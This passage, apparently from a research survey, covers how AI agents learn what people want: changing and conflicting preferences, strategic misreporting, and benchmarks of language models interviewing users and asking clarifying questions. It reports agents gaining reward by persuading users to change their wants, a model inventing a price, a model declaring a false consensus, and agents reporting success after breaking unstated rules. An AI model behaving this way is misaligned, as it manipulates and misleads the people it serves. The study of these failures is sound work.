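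The 2% is an assumption, and a real agent would struggle to measure it. If people's answers are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two answers given a month apart would disagree 18% of the time even if nobody's wants changed. With a 2% chance of change, they would disagree 19.3% of the time. An agent would need thousands of pairs of answers to detect the difference, and one person will never provide that many.

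Wants also don't change at a steady rate. A new client or a new law can change several at once after months without any change. An agent may therefore do better to ask again after events that are likely to change what the user wants than to ask on a fixed schedule. For example, a message that mentions an audit is a better reason to ask about the invoices again than the fact that another month has passed.

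### What the learning guarantees assume

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, from July 2026, instead studies a game that a person and an assistant play over many rounds, in which the person's preference can be different every round. The person's action gives the assistant a new signal each round, so the assistant never has to rely on an old answer.

The paper measures success against the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, one for how the person signals each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each signal. It proves that the person and assistant can learn to earn, on average, at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what that pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks as they play. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

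The total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round falls roughly as 1/T^(1/4). If the two players agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions will represent the assistant's strategies, the shortfall per round falls as 1/√T. With rewards between 0 and 1 in each round, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 without the agreement and 0.01 with it.

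These guarantees require the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which ordinary users won't do. They also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. The preferences may vary in any pattern, but nothing the assistant does in one round can affect what the person wants in the next. This assumption allows for changes caused by a new client or a new law, but not for wants that the assistant suggested or that formed while the person was answering. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

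### When the agent can change what people want

An agent that can influence someone's wants may find it easier to change them than to satisfy them. Suppose a batch of old records arrives every month and the person wants them archived. The agent archives clumsily, so the person gets a reward of 6 a month. If the agent instead spent the first month arguing for deletion, the reward that month would be 0, but the person would come to want the records deleted, and every later batch would bring a reward of 10.

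| Months the agent plans for | Archive every batch | Persuade, then delete |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 12 | 72 | 110 |

An agent that plans at least three months ahead and scores each reward by what the person wants at that time will choose persuasion. Judged by the person's original wants, each deletion would score −40 and the year would total −440. The agent could persuade the person without saying anything false, for example by mentioning the price of storage every day.

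*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. Making the system plan less far ahead can help, as it does in the two-month row of the table, but only partly. The paper also compares eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. Each either leaves room for unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

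The records example shows why a simple fix is hard to find. Judging the agent by the person's original wants would remove its reason to persuade them. But the agent would also keep archiving after the person had learned, for good reasons of their own, that the files were worthless. Judging it by their latest wants takes account of what they have learned, but restores its reason to persuade them.

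### What software teams do about change

Software teams mostly accept that requirements will change. Dasanayake (2019) describes change as natural in software projects but able to harm cost, schedule and quality when teams manage it badly. One way to manage it is to deliver in short cycles. *Assumptions Underlying Agile Software Development Processes* (2014) examines the principle that developers should welcome changing requirements even late in a project, and the practice of planning only one cycle at a time to accommodate those changes.

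*Scope Creep or Embrace Change* gives this some support. It counted a project as successful if the respondent rated it successful or better on benefits to the client, technical quality, cost, time and efficiency. Among agile projects, 31% of those with heavy change were successful, compared with 15% of those with less. Heavy change was associated with better results only where the team delivered working software more than four times a year. Among the other projects, 25% of those with less change were successful and none of those with heavy change were, but only four had heavy change.

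According to the paper, there is no obvious reason why more change should make success easier. Its tentative explanation is that frequent delivery goes along with more involved clients and more skilled teams. The reason for the changes also mattered. Among agile projects with heavy change, respondents called 22% problematic when the changes came from learning, 50% when they came from outside and 60% when they came from weak early analysis, though these groups were small.

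An agent can easily work in short cycles. It could archive the files from one year, let the person work with the result for a week, and then do the rest. This would help when people realize late what they want or when their circumstances change. It wouldn't make a permanent deletion safer, and more rounds of suggestions would give the agent more chances to influence the person.

Change control works by slowing changes down. Once the client has formally accepted the specification, anyone who wants a change has to submit a request, and a person or board decides on it. Survey data in *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018) suggest that companies set up this process only after that acceptance. Changes made during the interviews are therefore not checked this way, even though the students in the camp experiment added most of their content at that stage.

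Ferrari and colleagues recommend that analysts systematically check requirements with stakeholders, partly to catch unwanted additions. An agent could make this easier by recording who raised each want and when. The record below is an illustration, and none of the studies here tested one like it.

| Want | Date | Who raised it | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free some space on the shared drive | 8 January | The person | If the drive is replaced |
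| Delete files from before 2020 | 8 January | The agent, and the person agreed | Before any permanent deletion |
| Keep invoices for the auditor | 2 March | The person | If the auditor or the law changes |

In the camp experiment, a column recording who raised each want would have shown that the social feed was an analyst's idea, and the customer could have struck it out. An AI agent could use the same column to see which wants most need checking, because agreeing to a suggestion is weaker evidence of wanting something than asking for it.

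To avoid a leading question when it checks, the agent could ask what should now happen to the files from before 2020, and mention the January answer only if the new one differs.

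## When several people want different things

The old records are on a shared drive, so the person who asked for the clean-up may not be the only one who cares about them. Finance may want to keep files that IT wants to delete, and a former client whose details are in those files may not know about the discussion. Before settling such a disagreement, an analyst or agent has to find out who the other people are and get honest answers from them.

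### Deciding whom to ask

Analysts can rarely ask everyone. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* advises them to choose a sample by people's roles, stakes and knowledge. The sample should cover every relevant level and area of the organisation. Otherwise the requirements may reflect only the views of the people who are easiest to reach or the most outspoken.

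People who never use the system are especially easy to miss. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) calls them indirect stakeholders. In its telemedicine example, the indirect stakeholders included young doctors who had not yet earned good ratings. The direct stakeholders included elderly people who would benefit from the service but had no internet access, so they could not have answered an online survey about it. Monash University's *Human-centric Requirements Engineering, Stakeholder Identification* describes indirect stakeholders as frequently overlooked and gives the example of people falsely arrested because of flawed facial recognition.

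*A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation* (Pacheco and Garcia, 2012) examined 47 studies and found no standard method. Of the 40 studies that dealt with ways to identify stakeholders, six only listed types of stakeholder, 23 also looked at how stakeholders interact, and 11 assessed their priorities or skills. The review recommends consulting all likely sources of requirements, sorting users into classes, and writing an explicit list of stakeholders early on. But it notes that the standards containing such advice don't explain how to find all the stakeholders.

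Pacheco and Garcia suggest that analysts neglect this work because the answer seems obvious, or because consulting fewer people causes fewer conflicts in the short term. They argue that missing a group leaves the requirements incomplete, and that including the wrong people adds requirements that meet no real need. Only two of the 47 papers addressed these consequences, so we can't tell from the review how much damage such mistakes usually do.

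### Letting stakeholders name each other

You can find overlooked stakeholders by asking the known ones who else should have a say, then asking those people the same question. In *StakeNet using social networks to analyse the stakeholders of large-scale software projects*, Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein tried this on a system with 30,000 users. Using data from 68 stakeholders, they found that the project had left out a critical role, which had significantly affected its success.

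*StakeRare* (Lim and Finkelstein, 2012) extended the method to requirements. Stakeholders rate an initial list of requirements, and the system suggests other requirements they may want, much as an online shop suggests products that similar customers liked. It then ranks the requirements, giving more weight to ratings from people with more influence on the project. Using data from 87 stakeholders, StakeRare produced a more complete and more accurately ranked list than the project's own method, in much less time.

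The system controlled access to buildings at University College London. According to Shape of Code's *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), which reanalysed Lim's data, the search grew from 22 names and 28 roles to 127 names and 70 roles after four rounds. Rankings of the roles based on these and similar recommendations correlated with the ranking in the project's own records at 0.46 to 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match.

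Lim collected the recommendations after the system was in use, so people may have named those who had turned out to matter. Influence is also different from having a lot at stake. A night cleaner who can't get into the building without a card might depend on the system more than most managers do, but have no colleagues who think to recommend them.

An agent can easily use the basic method. It can ask "Who else uses these files?" and then ask the same question of each person named in the answers.

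### Agreement that nobody means

Bringing everyone together doesn't guarantee that they will say what they want. In a story by the management scholar Jerry Harvey, four people travel 106 miles through a dust storm to eat bad food in Abilene, Texas. None of them wanted to go, but each agreed because they thought the others did. Harvey called this the Abilene paradox. It differs from groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group sincerely believe in a bad decision.

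Appan, Mellarkod and Browne (2005), in *The Role of the Abilene Paradox in Group Requirements Elicitation Processes*, argue that requirements workshops are prone to the Abilene paradox, in which a group agrees to something its members privately don't want, because participants often barely know each other and may have a superior in the room. They list five possible causes and test two: anxiety about acting on what you believe, and imagining the bad things that will happen if you do.

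In their experiment, 64 students rated possible features of a shopping website. A week later, each student joined a workshop with four other people, all secretly working for the researchers. The group discussed four features on which the student had strong views, and the student always spoke last. On the first two, all four of the others took the opposite view. On the other two, the researchers had one of them side with the student, because Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s had found that people conform much less when they have an ally.

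To make some students anxious about speaking up, the researchers told them that anyone who disagreed with the group would have to write a page explaining why. They told others that the group's ratings would decide up to five points of their course credit. The rest got no special instructions.

Appan and colleagues conclude that people will agree with a group even when this contradicts their earlier beliefs. Their finding is better evidence of conformity than of the Abilene paradox, since the planted members appeared to want what they said they wanted, whereas everyone in the Abilene story privately agreed. Some students may also have sincerely changed their minds.

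The paper proposes anonymous online workshops, or having someone argue against the group's favoured option, but tests neither. An agent could get much of the benefit of anonymity by asking each person privately, before anyone sees the others' answers.

An AI system would still have to notice when the answers conflict. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, had 26 language models arrange meetings for simulated users. In one case, Llama-3-70B, an old model, declared a consensus although a participant had said they couldn't attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time overall, with 85.2% when participants disclosed all of their availability at first and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it.

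### Strategic answers

Some stakeholders hide what they want in order to get their way, which people who go along with a group usually aren't trying to do. A department may call every feature essential because it expects to get only half of them. It may hide that it could manage without a feature, or demand something it doesn't want so it has something to concede later. Appan and colleagues cite a case study in which future users told analysts things they didn't believe, to please their superiors and avoid trouble. None of the studies here measured how often stakeholders exaggerate, so the clearest account of exaggeration comes from theory.

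In the single-user assistance game, a person has no reason to mislead the agent, because both receive the same reward. With two people, the agent pursues some combination of their rewards while each person pursues their own. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the game is then no longer fully cooperative.

### Whose reward counts

In a multi-principal assistance game, an agent serves several people, each with a private reward function. The agent tries to maximise a social welfare function, which turns everyone's rewards into a single number. The function could add the rewards up or take the smallest one, which favours whoever would do worst.

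Suppose finance and IT value three ways of handling the old records as follows.

| Action | Finance | IT | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Archive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Leave alone | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of the rewards will leave the files alone, and one that maximizes the smallest reward will archive them. Asking finance and IT more about what they want won't settle which rule is right, because that depends on what is fair. The table also assumes that a 10 means as much to finance as to IT. In part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards add up to the same total. This stops anyone from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers, but it is also a decision about fairness.

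Yang and colleagues multiply each person's reward by a priority weight that somebody else has set. In one of their tests, a chief executive's instructions override an engineer's. They describe this ranking as a test setting and warn that relying on seniority could reinforce unequal power. Even with the ranking supplied, most models did worse when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

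Sometimes nobody has the authority to decide how much weight each person's goals should get. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that work for different people, observes that an agent working for one person can always refer a conflict to that person, but if Alice's agent disagrees with Bob's, there may be no one who can decide.

### How misreporting pays

Suppose the agent adds up the rewards in the table, and IT claims that leaving the files alone is worth 0 to it, when the true value is 3. The reported sums become 11, 10 and 10, so the agent deletes the files. IT now gets 10 instead of 3, but finance gets 1 instead of 10, and the true total falls from 13 to 11.

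Switching to a rule that maximizes the smallest reward doesn't help. Finance can claim that an archive is worth only 2 to it, which makes leaving the files alone look best. Finance then gets 10 instead of 5, and IT gets 3 instead of 5.

Averaging has the same weakness. Suppose finance wants to delete 20% of the files, the legal department 35% and IT 50%, and the agent deletes the average, 35%. If IT says 95% instead, the average rises to 50%, which is what IT wanted. Fickinger and colleagues show in a December 2020 follow-up that a common way of learning from several people's demonstrations allows this kind of exaggeration, and that a computer can quickly work out how far to exaggerate. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters made it produce racist comments by sending it large numbers of extreme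 messages.

A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows that the problem is general. If a rule involves no chance and gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, then either one person decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. A majority vote on whether to delete or archive files gives nobody a reason to lie, but if leaving the files alone becomes a third option, someone may vote for their second choice to block their last. Fickinger and colleagues show that the theorem also covers agents that learn from demonstrations, provided people care much less about the demonstrations themselves than about what the agent does afterwards.

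### What makes honesty pay

Given that condition, one possible remedy is for the agent to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and IT handles 11 batches of files itself before the agent handles one. If IT misleads the agent by handling its own batches in a way it doesn't like, IT loses at least 1 on each, or 11 in all. It can gain at most 10 from the agent's batch, so it does better by being honest. But people then have to handle 11 of the 12 batches themselves, so the agent doesn't save them much work.

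Giving voters a smaller stake in the vote itself also reduces how often they could gain by misreporting. For three people voting on three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that someone could gain by misreporting in a third of cases. This fell to a ninth if the vote was also an action that mattered as much to the voter as the final result. The July 2020 version of the paper instead gives the reduction as a ninth, which would leave two ninths. Both figures show an improvement, but its size is unclear.

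When people have a reason to mislead the agent, it may learn more from watching their real work than from asking them, because answers usually don't commit them to anything. But actions mostly show people's first choices. If Finance left the files alone and IT deleted them, an agent that only watched would not learn that both could accept archiving them.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem in training AI systems on people's choices between two outputs. They prove that a single dishonest person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that a method that prevents this completely, by making honesty everyone's best policy, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of people.

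Their compromise relies on the median, the middle value. The median of 20%, 35% and 50% is 35%, and it stays there if IT says 95% instead of 50%. Under certain assumptions, including that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, their method leaves people little to gain by lying and approaches the best total reward as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. It would still be 35% even if deleting more than 20% of the files would ruin finance.

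### Recording a conflict

Deleting 35% of the files may give neither finance nor IT what it needs, and the figure doesn't show why they disagreed. Finance might need only the invoices, and IT might only want space on the drive. Moving the invoices elsewhere would then satisfy both. An analyst can discover this only by considering what each department wants separately.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a way to do this for values such as privacy and autonomy. Analysts ask stakeholders about their values and record them as goals, alongside what the system should do. Software then translates the goals into rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless something else is true" and checks the rules for conflicts.

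For the old records, one rule might be "when the drive is full, delete files from before 2020", and another "when finance marks a file, keep it". Each is reasonable by itself, but they conflict when the drive is full and finance has marked a pre-2020 file. They conflict only in that case, and it might not occur to anyone in an interview.

The researchers tried their approach on a sensor network that monitors a patient's health. Patients can switch from full to partial monitoring when they withdraw some of their consent. The software found that two rules would conflict if a patient did this while the system was tracking them outdoors, because one required the tracking to stop and the other required it to go ahead.

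Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer objected that stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed that the system should anonymise the data and transmit them differently, and they removed the requirement restricting outdoor tracking.

No patient took part in the negotiation. A patient who had withdrawn consent might still object to anonymous tracking, and the engineer had an interest in keeping the sensors on. The case shows that the software can find a conflict, but not that people will settle it fairly. At least the written record lets a patient or a regulator see what the negotiators gave up and challenge the decision.

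### What one user can say about other people

Most assistants answer to one user but affect other people. An agent can learn from that user who those people are, what the user thinks they want, what the user has promised them and how much the user cares about them. But it can't learn what they want if the user doesn't know, and it can't get their consent from the user. The user may also have a reason to play down their objections, as a team lead might when software is about to screen the team's calls.

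The usual calculation of a question's value may not lead the agent to ask about other people's needs. Suppose deleting the files is worth 10 to the user and archiving them is worth 6. There is a 30% chance that a colleague needs the files and would lose 50 if the agent deleted them. If the user doesn't care about the colleague, the agent will delete the files whatever the answer, so asking "Does anyone else need these?" is worth nothing. If the colleague's loss counts as much as the user's, the agent should archive by default, and a reliable answer is worth 2.8. The question has some value as long as the colleague's loss counts more than 8% as much as the user's.

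If the user decides how much weight an agent gives each person's wishes, the agent will ignore everyone the user ignores. A minimum weight has to come from somewhere else, such as the law, an employer's policy or the agent's developer.

The agent could sometimes ask the other people directly, but this might reveal the user's private business, and they may answer strategically. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent dealing with outsiders for a user, for example by negotiating a bill over the phone, must stay loyal to the user, and that tests often wrongly count helpfulness to the other party as success. The company on the phone knows whose side the agent is on, so it has little reason to reveal the lowest price it would accept. Loyalty also doesn't settle how much harm to outsiders the agent should accept on the user's behalf.

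On a shared drive, the agent can use the access log to see who else has opened the files, without asking anyone. If a colleague opened one last week, the agent can suggest that the user check with them before it deletes anything. But the log won't include the former client whose details are in the files.

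## How well language models do the interviewing

A language model can conduct an entire requirements interview, and since 2025 several groups of researchers have tested how well it does so. Their results go out of date within months. The interviewing tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, or models from around the end of 2025, while the newest tests of coding agents, from October 2026, include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Sometimes a person answers the model's questions, but more often a simulated user does.

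### Interviews with students playing customers

In *LLMREI*, GPT-4o conducted 33 interviews with participants who were mostly computer science students. Each participant read a description of a business and then played its owner. One business was a hair and nail salon that needed software for appointments and staff schedules, and the other was a company with three ski resorts that wanted online booking. The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resorts.

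In 16 of the interviews, the model had a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions". In the other 17, it had a long prompt full of interviewing advice. With the short prompt, the model fully drew out 61% of the requirements and part of another 13%. It did slightly worse with the long prompt, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers didn't measure how many requirements human interviewers would have drawn out in the same scenarios, so it is hard to say whether 61% is good.

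Participants read the transcript of someone else's interview and rated it for common faults, such as overlong questions. The model's interviews were rated similarly to 18 interviews that students with some training had conducted in an earlier experiment. The long prompt helped most with faults it specifically mentioned. For example, interviews with that prompt more often ended with a summary.

The list of faults was designed for human interviewers, and it missed some of the model's mistakes. In one interview, the user asked what the project would cost, and the model made up a price. In another, the model asked for the user's email address to arrange a second meeting. When users seemed short of time, it sometimes ended the interview without giving a summary or asking who else to consult. One participant, asked how a customer would make a booking, wasn't sure and asked for help. The model wrote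 the steps itself, so if the participant accepted them, the resulting requirements were mostly the model's idea.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 50 transcripts of interviews by students. The fine-tuned versions did worse than GPT-4o with either prompt, asked incoherent questions and once switched to another language. Training on only the ten best transcripts worked better than training on all 50. Using an older model may explain part of the failure, but the better results from the smaller set suggest that a model can learn mistakes from poor interviewers.

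### A test with hidden requirements

Interviews with people are slow to run and hard to repeat. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) introduced an automatic test with 101 scenarios. Annotators created each scenario by removing details from a full description of a website, leaving a vague request. The interviewer has to find the removed details, or "implicit requirements", of which there are about six per website.

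The model under test asks one question at a time for up to 20 turns and can stop early. A simulated user answers from the list of hidden requirements and reveals one only if the question is about it. A second language model judges whether each question concerns a requirement the interviewer hasn't found yet.

The main score is coverage, the number of requirements found divided by the number hidden. A second score measures efficiency by giving more credit to early finds. A successful question in position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for the first question, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The efficiency score is the total credit divided by the maximum possible for an interview of that length.

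Suppose a website has six hidden requirements and the interviewer asks four questions, and only the second and fourth succeed. Coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Efficiency is (0.63 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43), or 0.41. If the first two questions had succeeded instead, coverage would be the same but efficiency would rise to 0.64. An interviewer that stopped after one successful question would have an efficiency of 1 but a coverage of 0.17.

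Each model took the test twice, once asking its questions directly and once reasoning step by step before each question.

| Model | Coverage, direct | Coverage, with reasoning | Turns, direct | Turns, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 20.0 | 8.1 |
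| Qwen3 235B | 0.13 | 0.14 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.11 | 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

The best model found only about two of the six requirements. GPT-5.2 found fewer than one requirement per website on average, despite using nearly all of its 20 turns. Reasoning shortened the interviews of five models, but coverage fell for four models and rose for three. It improved every model's efficiency score, perhaps partly because a high score is easier to get in a short interview. Reasoning also did not make models ask more questions in REVOIR's tests.

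No model found more than 1% of the requirements about style, such as layout and visual taste. But DeepSeek V3.2 found 48% of the requirements about how users interact with the website and 46% of those about its content.

One reason to doubt that the scores are really this low is that the paper's own figures are inconsistent. It reports that 51% of Claude Opus 4.5's exploratory questions uncovered a requirement, which would come to about three requirements per website over six turns. But the model's coverage of 0.08 comes to half a requirement per website.

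The instructions also mattered a great deal. Some of the same researchers ran the test again for a paper posted in May, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), *From Chat to Interview*. Coverage was 0.39 with the three-sentence prompt from *LLMREI*, compared with 0.13 with the plain instructions. The February scores are therefore a poor guide to what these models could do with a better prompt.

GPT-4o had done better than 0.39 with the same prompt when people were answering, perhaps partly because people volunteer information. One participant playing the owner of the ski resorts answered a message about staff with the size of every department and an explanation of who should have access to what. The simulated user answers in at most three sentences and never volunteers anything. The lists of requirements also differed, since those for the salon and the resorts included main functions that an owner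 would probably mention unprompted.

### Follow-up questions that people rate highly

Other researchers have judged single questions instead of whole interviews. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) used 14 real interviews about how people find an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. The interviewers were graduate students with industry experience and some training. The researchers picked 20 of the interviewers' follow-up questions, gave GPT-4o the conversation up to each one, and had it write its own.

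Online participants then rated either the interviewers' questions or GPT-4o's on six-point scales for relevance, clarity and how informative an answer each question would encourage. GPT-4o's questions scored 0.2 points higher on all three scales, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

For a second comparison, the researchers collected 14 interviewing mistakes from the literature, such as using jargon, accepting an unclear answer or failing to ask about alternatives. GPT-4o and an analyst with three years' experience each rewrote questions from the interviews to avoid a particular mistake. Raters thought GPT-4o's version avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs, and they rated its questions higher for relevance, clarity and informativeness. One analyst wrote all the human versions, so the result is weak evidence about analysts in general.

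Avoiding all 14 mistakes at once was much harder. GPT-4o tried this with 30 questions and judged that only one succeeded, although 28 avoided at least 11 of the mistakes. Its most common failure was not asking about alternatives.

Nobody asked the interviewees GPT-4o's questions, so the raters had to guess how informative the answers would be. The raters also saw only the conversation so far, and a question can follow well from that while leading away from what matters. In the old records example, "Which files from before 2020 do you still open?" is clear, relevant and likely to get an informative answer. But if the biggest risk is a legal duty to keep invoices, which nobody has mentioned, a series of questions like this could get the highest ratings without ever uncovering that duty.

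Still, avoiding mistakes seems to help with coverage. In the May test, a prompt based on Shen and colleagues' list of mistakes scored 0.52, more than either prompt from *LLMREI*. But it found only 17% of the style requirements, which suggests that better wording does little to uncover requirements on topics the interviewer never raises.

### An interviewer with a map of topics

The May paper's main purpose was to test OntoAgent, a system that gives the interviewer a map of topics to cover. The researchers call the map an experience ontology because it is meant to stand in for what an experienced analyst knows to ask about. It is a tree with three levels. The top level contains broad aspects of a website, which experts supply. The second contains functions such as search or login, and the third contains details to settle, such as how to sort search results, each with a suggested question.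 A language model fills in the lower two levels by reading descriptions of other websites.

Before the interview, OntoAgent ranks the branches by how closely they relate to the user's request. It reranks the remaining details before each question, using what the user has said since. If the user says they don't need a login, it drops every question about logins. After several fruitless questions about one aspect, it asks whether the user has anything to add about it, and moves on if not.

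| Version, each adding to the one above | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.13 |
| With the map of topics | 0.41 |
| Ranks topics before the interview | 0.58 |
| Ranks them again before each question | 0.64 |
| Drops topics the user rejects | 0.69 |

The full system beat the best rival prompt by 0.17, and it still scored between 0.55 and 0.68 when each of six other language models replaced GPT-5.1. It found 55% of the style requirements. The models in the February test had evidently missed style requirements mostly because they didn't ask about them.

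This gain probably overstates what a map would add elsewhere. The three aspects at the top of the tree are interaction, content and style, which are also the test's three categories of hidden requirements. The descriptions used to fill in the tree came from the same collection as the test's websites, although the researchers kept the two sets of websites separate. OntoAgent therefore had a guide to the kinds of requirements in the test, though not to the specific requirements, and an analyst starting work in an unfamiliar field has no such guide.

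OntoAgent also often asks "Do you need this?" and records a requirement when the user agrees. The simulated user agrees only to what is on its list, but a real person might agree to a feature because it sounds sensible, which is a risk with leading questions. The test cannot count requirements that a user accepts only because the interviewer suggested them.

In a follow-up, six students with software backgrounds played the owners of the salon and the ski resorts. They rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the best rival. The paper doesn't report what these interviews uncovered.

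### Helping a human interviewer

A language model can also assist a human interviewer. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, built a tool that writes a script before the interview. During the conversation, it marks off the topics covered and suggests follow-up questions on request.

In their study, posted in August 2026, graduate students with industry experience interviewed people about a kind of app those people used, such as travel booking. Twenty-one interviewers had the tool but no training. Another 22 took a one-hour class, watched two short videos and wrote their own interview scripts.

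| Average per interview | With the tool | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions | 33.7 | 16.3 |
| Interviewer's turns | 54.5 | 32.1 |
| Goals found in the transcript | 47.5 | 38.6 |
| Goals per turn | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Share of goals that were concrete | 65% | 60% |

Interviewers with the tool covered fewer topics in more depth, and their interviews produced slightly more concrete requirements. The difference in the total number of goals was not quite statistically significant, and longer interviews could explain it. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

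The topic tracker was the simplest part of the tool and the most popular. Of the interviewers who used the tool, 86% found the tracker useful, compared with 48% for the suggested questions. They used only 28 of 140 suggestions word for word, often because the conversation had moved on before a suggestion appeared. Half said the interface distracted them.

The tool proposed topics from companies' business goals, then kept the seven or eight that the interviewer already knew best. This makes the interview more comfortable, but it could hinder discovery, because interviewers may most need to ask about topics they know nothing about.

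### How often coding agents ask

The models in these tests had the job of asking questions, whereas a coding agent has a task to finish and must detect for itself that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do so. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder, with six incomplete versions of each. In these versions, the goal, the context needed to do the work or a rule about what the agent may do was either vague or missing.

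One study ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. In three of the harnesses, agents asked the user for information or permission in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on incomplete tasks. In the fourth, the same models asked in 26.6% of runs. So a developer may be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

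In the other runs, agents looked for the information themselves, assumed something or failed to finish. What happened depended on what was missing.

| Version of the task | Finished | Finished without breaking a rule | Estimate if the user had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 77% | n/a |
| Goal missing | 14% | 13% | 37% |
| Context missing | 21% | 19% | 29% |
| Rule missing | 78% | 0% | 3% |

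When a rule was missing, agents finished as often as usual, but every finished run broke the rule. In the records example, an agent would delete everything and report success because nobody mentioned the invoices. The agents never saw the rule, but they also seldom asked whether there was one, so even perfect answers to the questions they did ask would have helped in very few runs.

The last column is an estimate because the agents got no replies. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result on the complete task. This assumes that one question would have elicited all the missing information.

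Agents can learn to ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification. In a different test, it asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. Some of the other agents in that test asked at similar rates but differed considerably in how well they chose when to ask.

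According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions and may ask about things the user has already explained. Its remedy is to write programs for the different answers a user might give, run them, and ask only if the programs behave differently. This would filter out many pointless questions, although two programs can differ in a way the user doesn't care about, as with the folder names.

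These figures all come from tests, so they don't show how often agents ask questions in everyday use, where people can interrupt an agent or add details as it works.

### How much the answers improve the work

When agents do ask, the answers can make a large difference. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each client had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers. A simulated client gave the coding agent an incomplete request and answered its questions. The agent then had to build the software without further help, and it succeeded only if the software passed every test.

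| Model | No questions | Questions first | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the performance that GPT-5.6 Luna lost by starting from an incomplete request, and 52% of the performance that GLM-5.3 Flash lost. Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks after asking questions (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60%). With only 100 tasks, chance could account for the differences among these three.

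The scores without questions may understate how well guessing works, because the tests run each program automatically and require particular commands and formats for input and output. An agent that didn't ask could build something the client would have been happy with and still fail because it chose a different format. The agents' instructions also told them to ask about these details, so the results show how much asking helps, but not whether the agents would have asked unprompted.

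Li and colleagues checked separately whether the agents had understood the client. After the conversation, a copy of each agent answered questions about the requirements, without seeing the software that another copy was building. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. When the client had fully explained a requirement, agents misunderstood it only 3% to 6% of the time. Even when an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software failed to meet it about one time in ten.

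*Asking What Matters* (2026), which also used a simulated user, found that agents' performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. It argues that a question is useful only if it concerns something that affects the result and the user can answer it. Someone who reports that a button doesn't work can say what they clicked, but probably not which function caused the fault.

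### What simulated users leave out

The evidence looks different when the tests are sorted by who answered and whose wants were at stake.

| Test | Who answered the questions | Whose wants |
|---|---|---|
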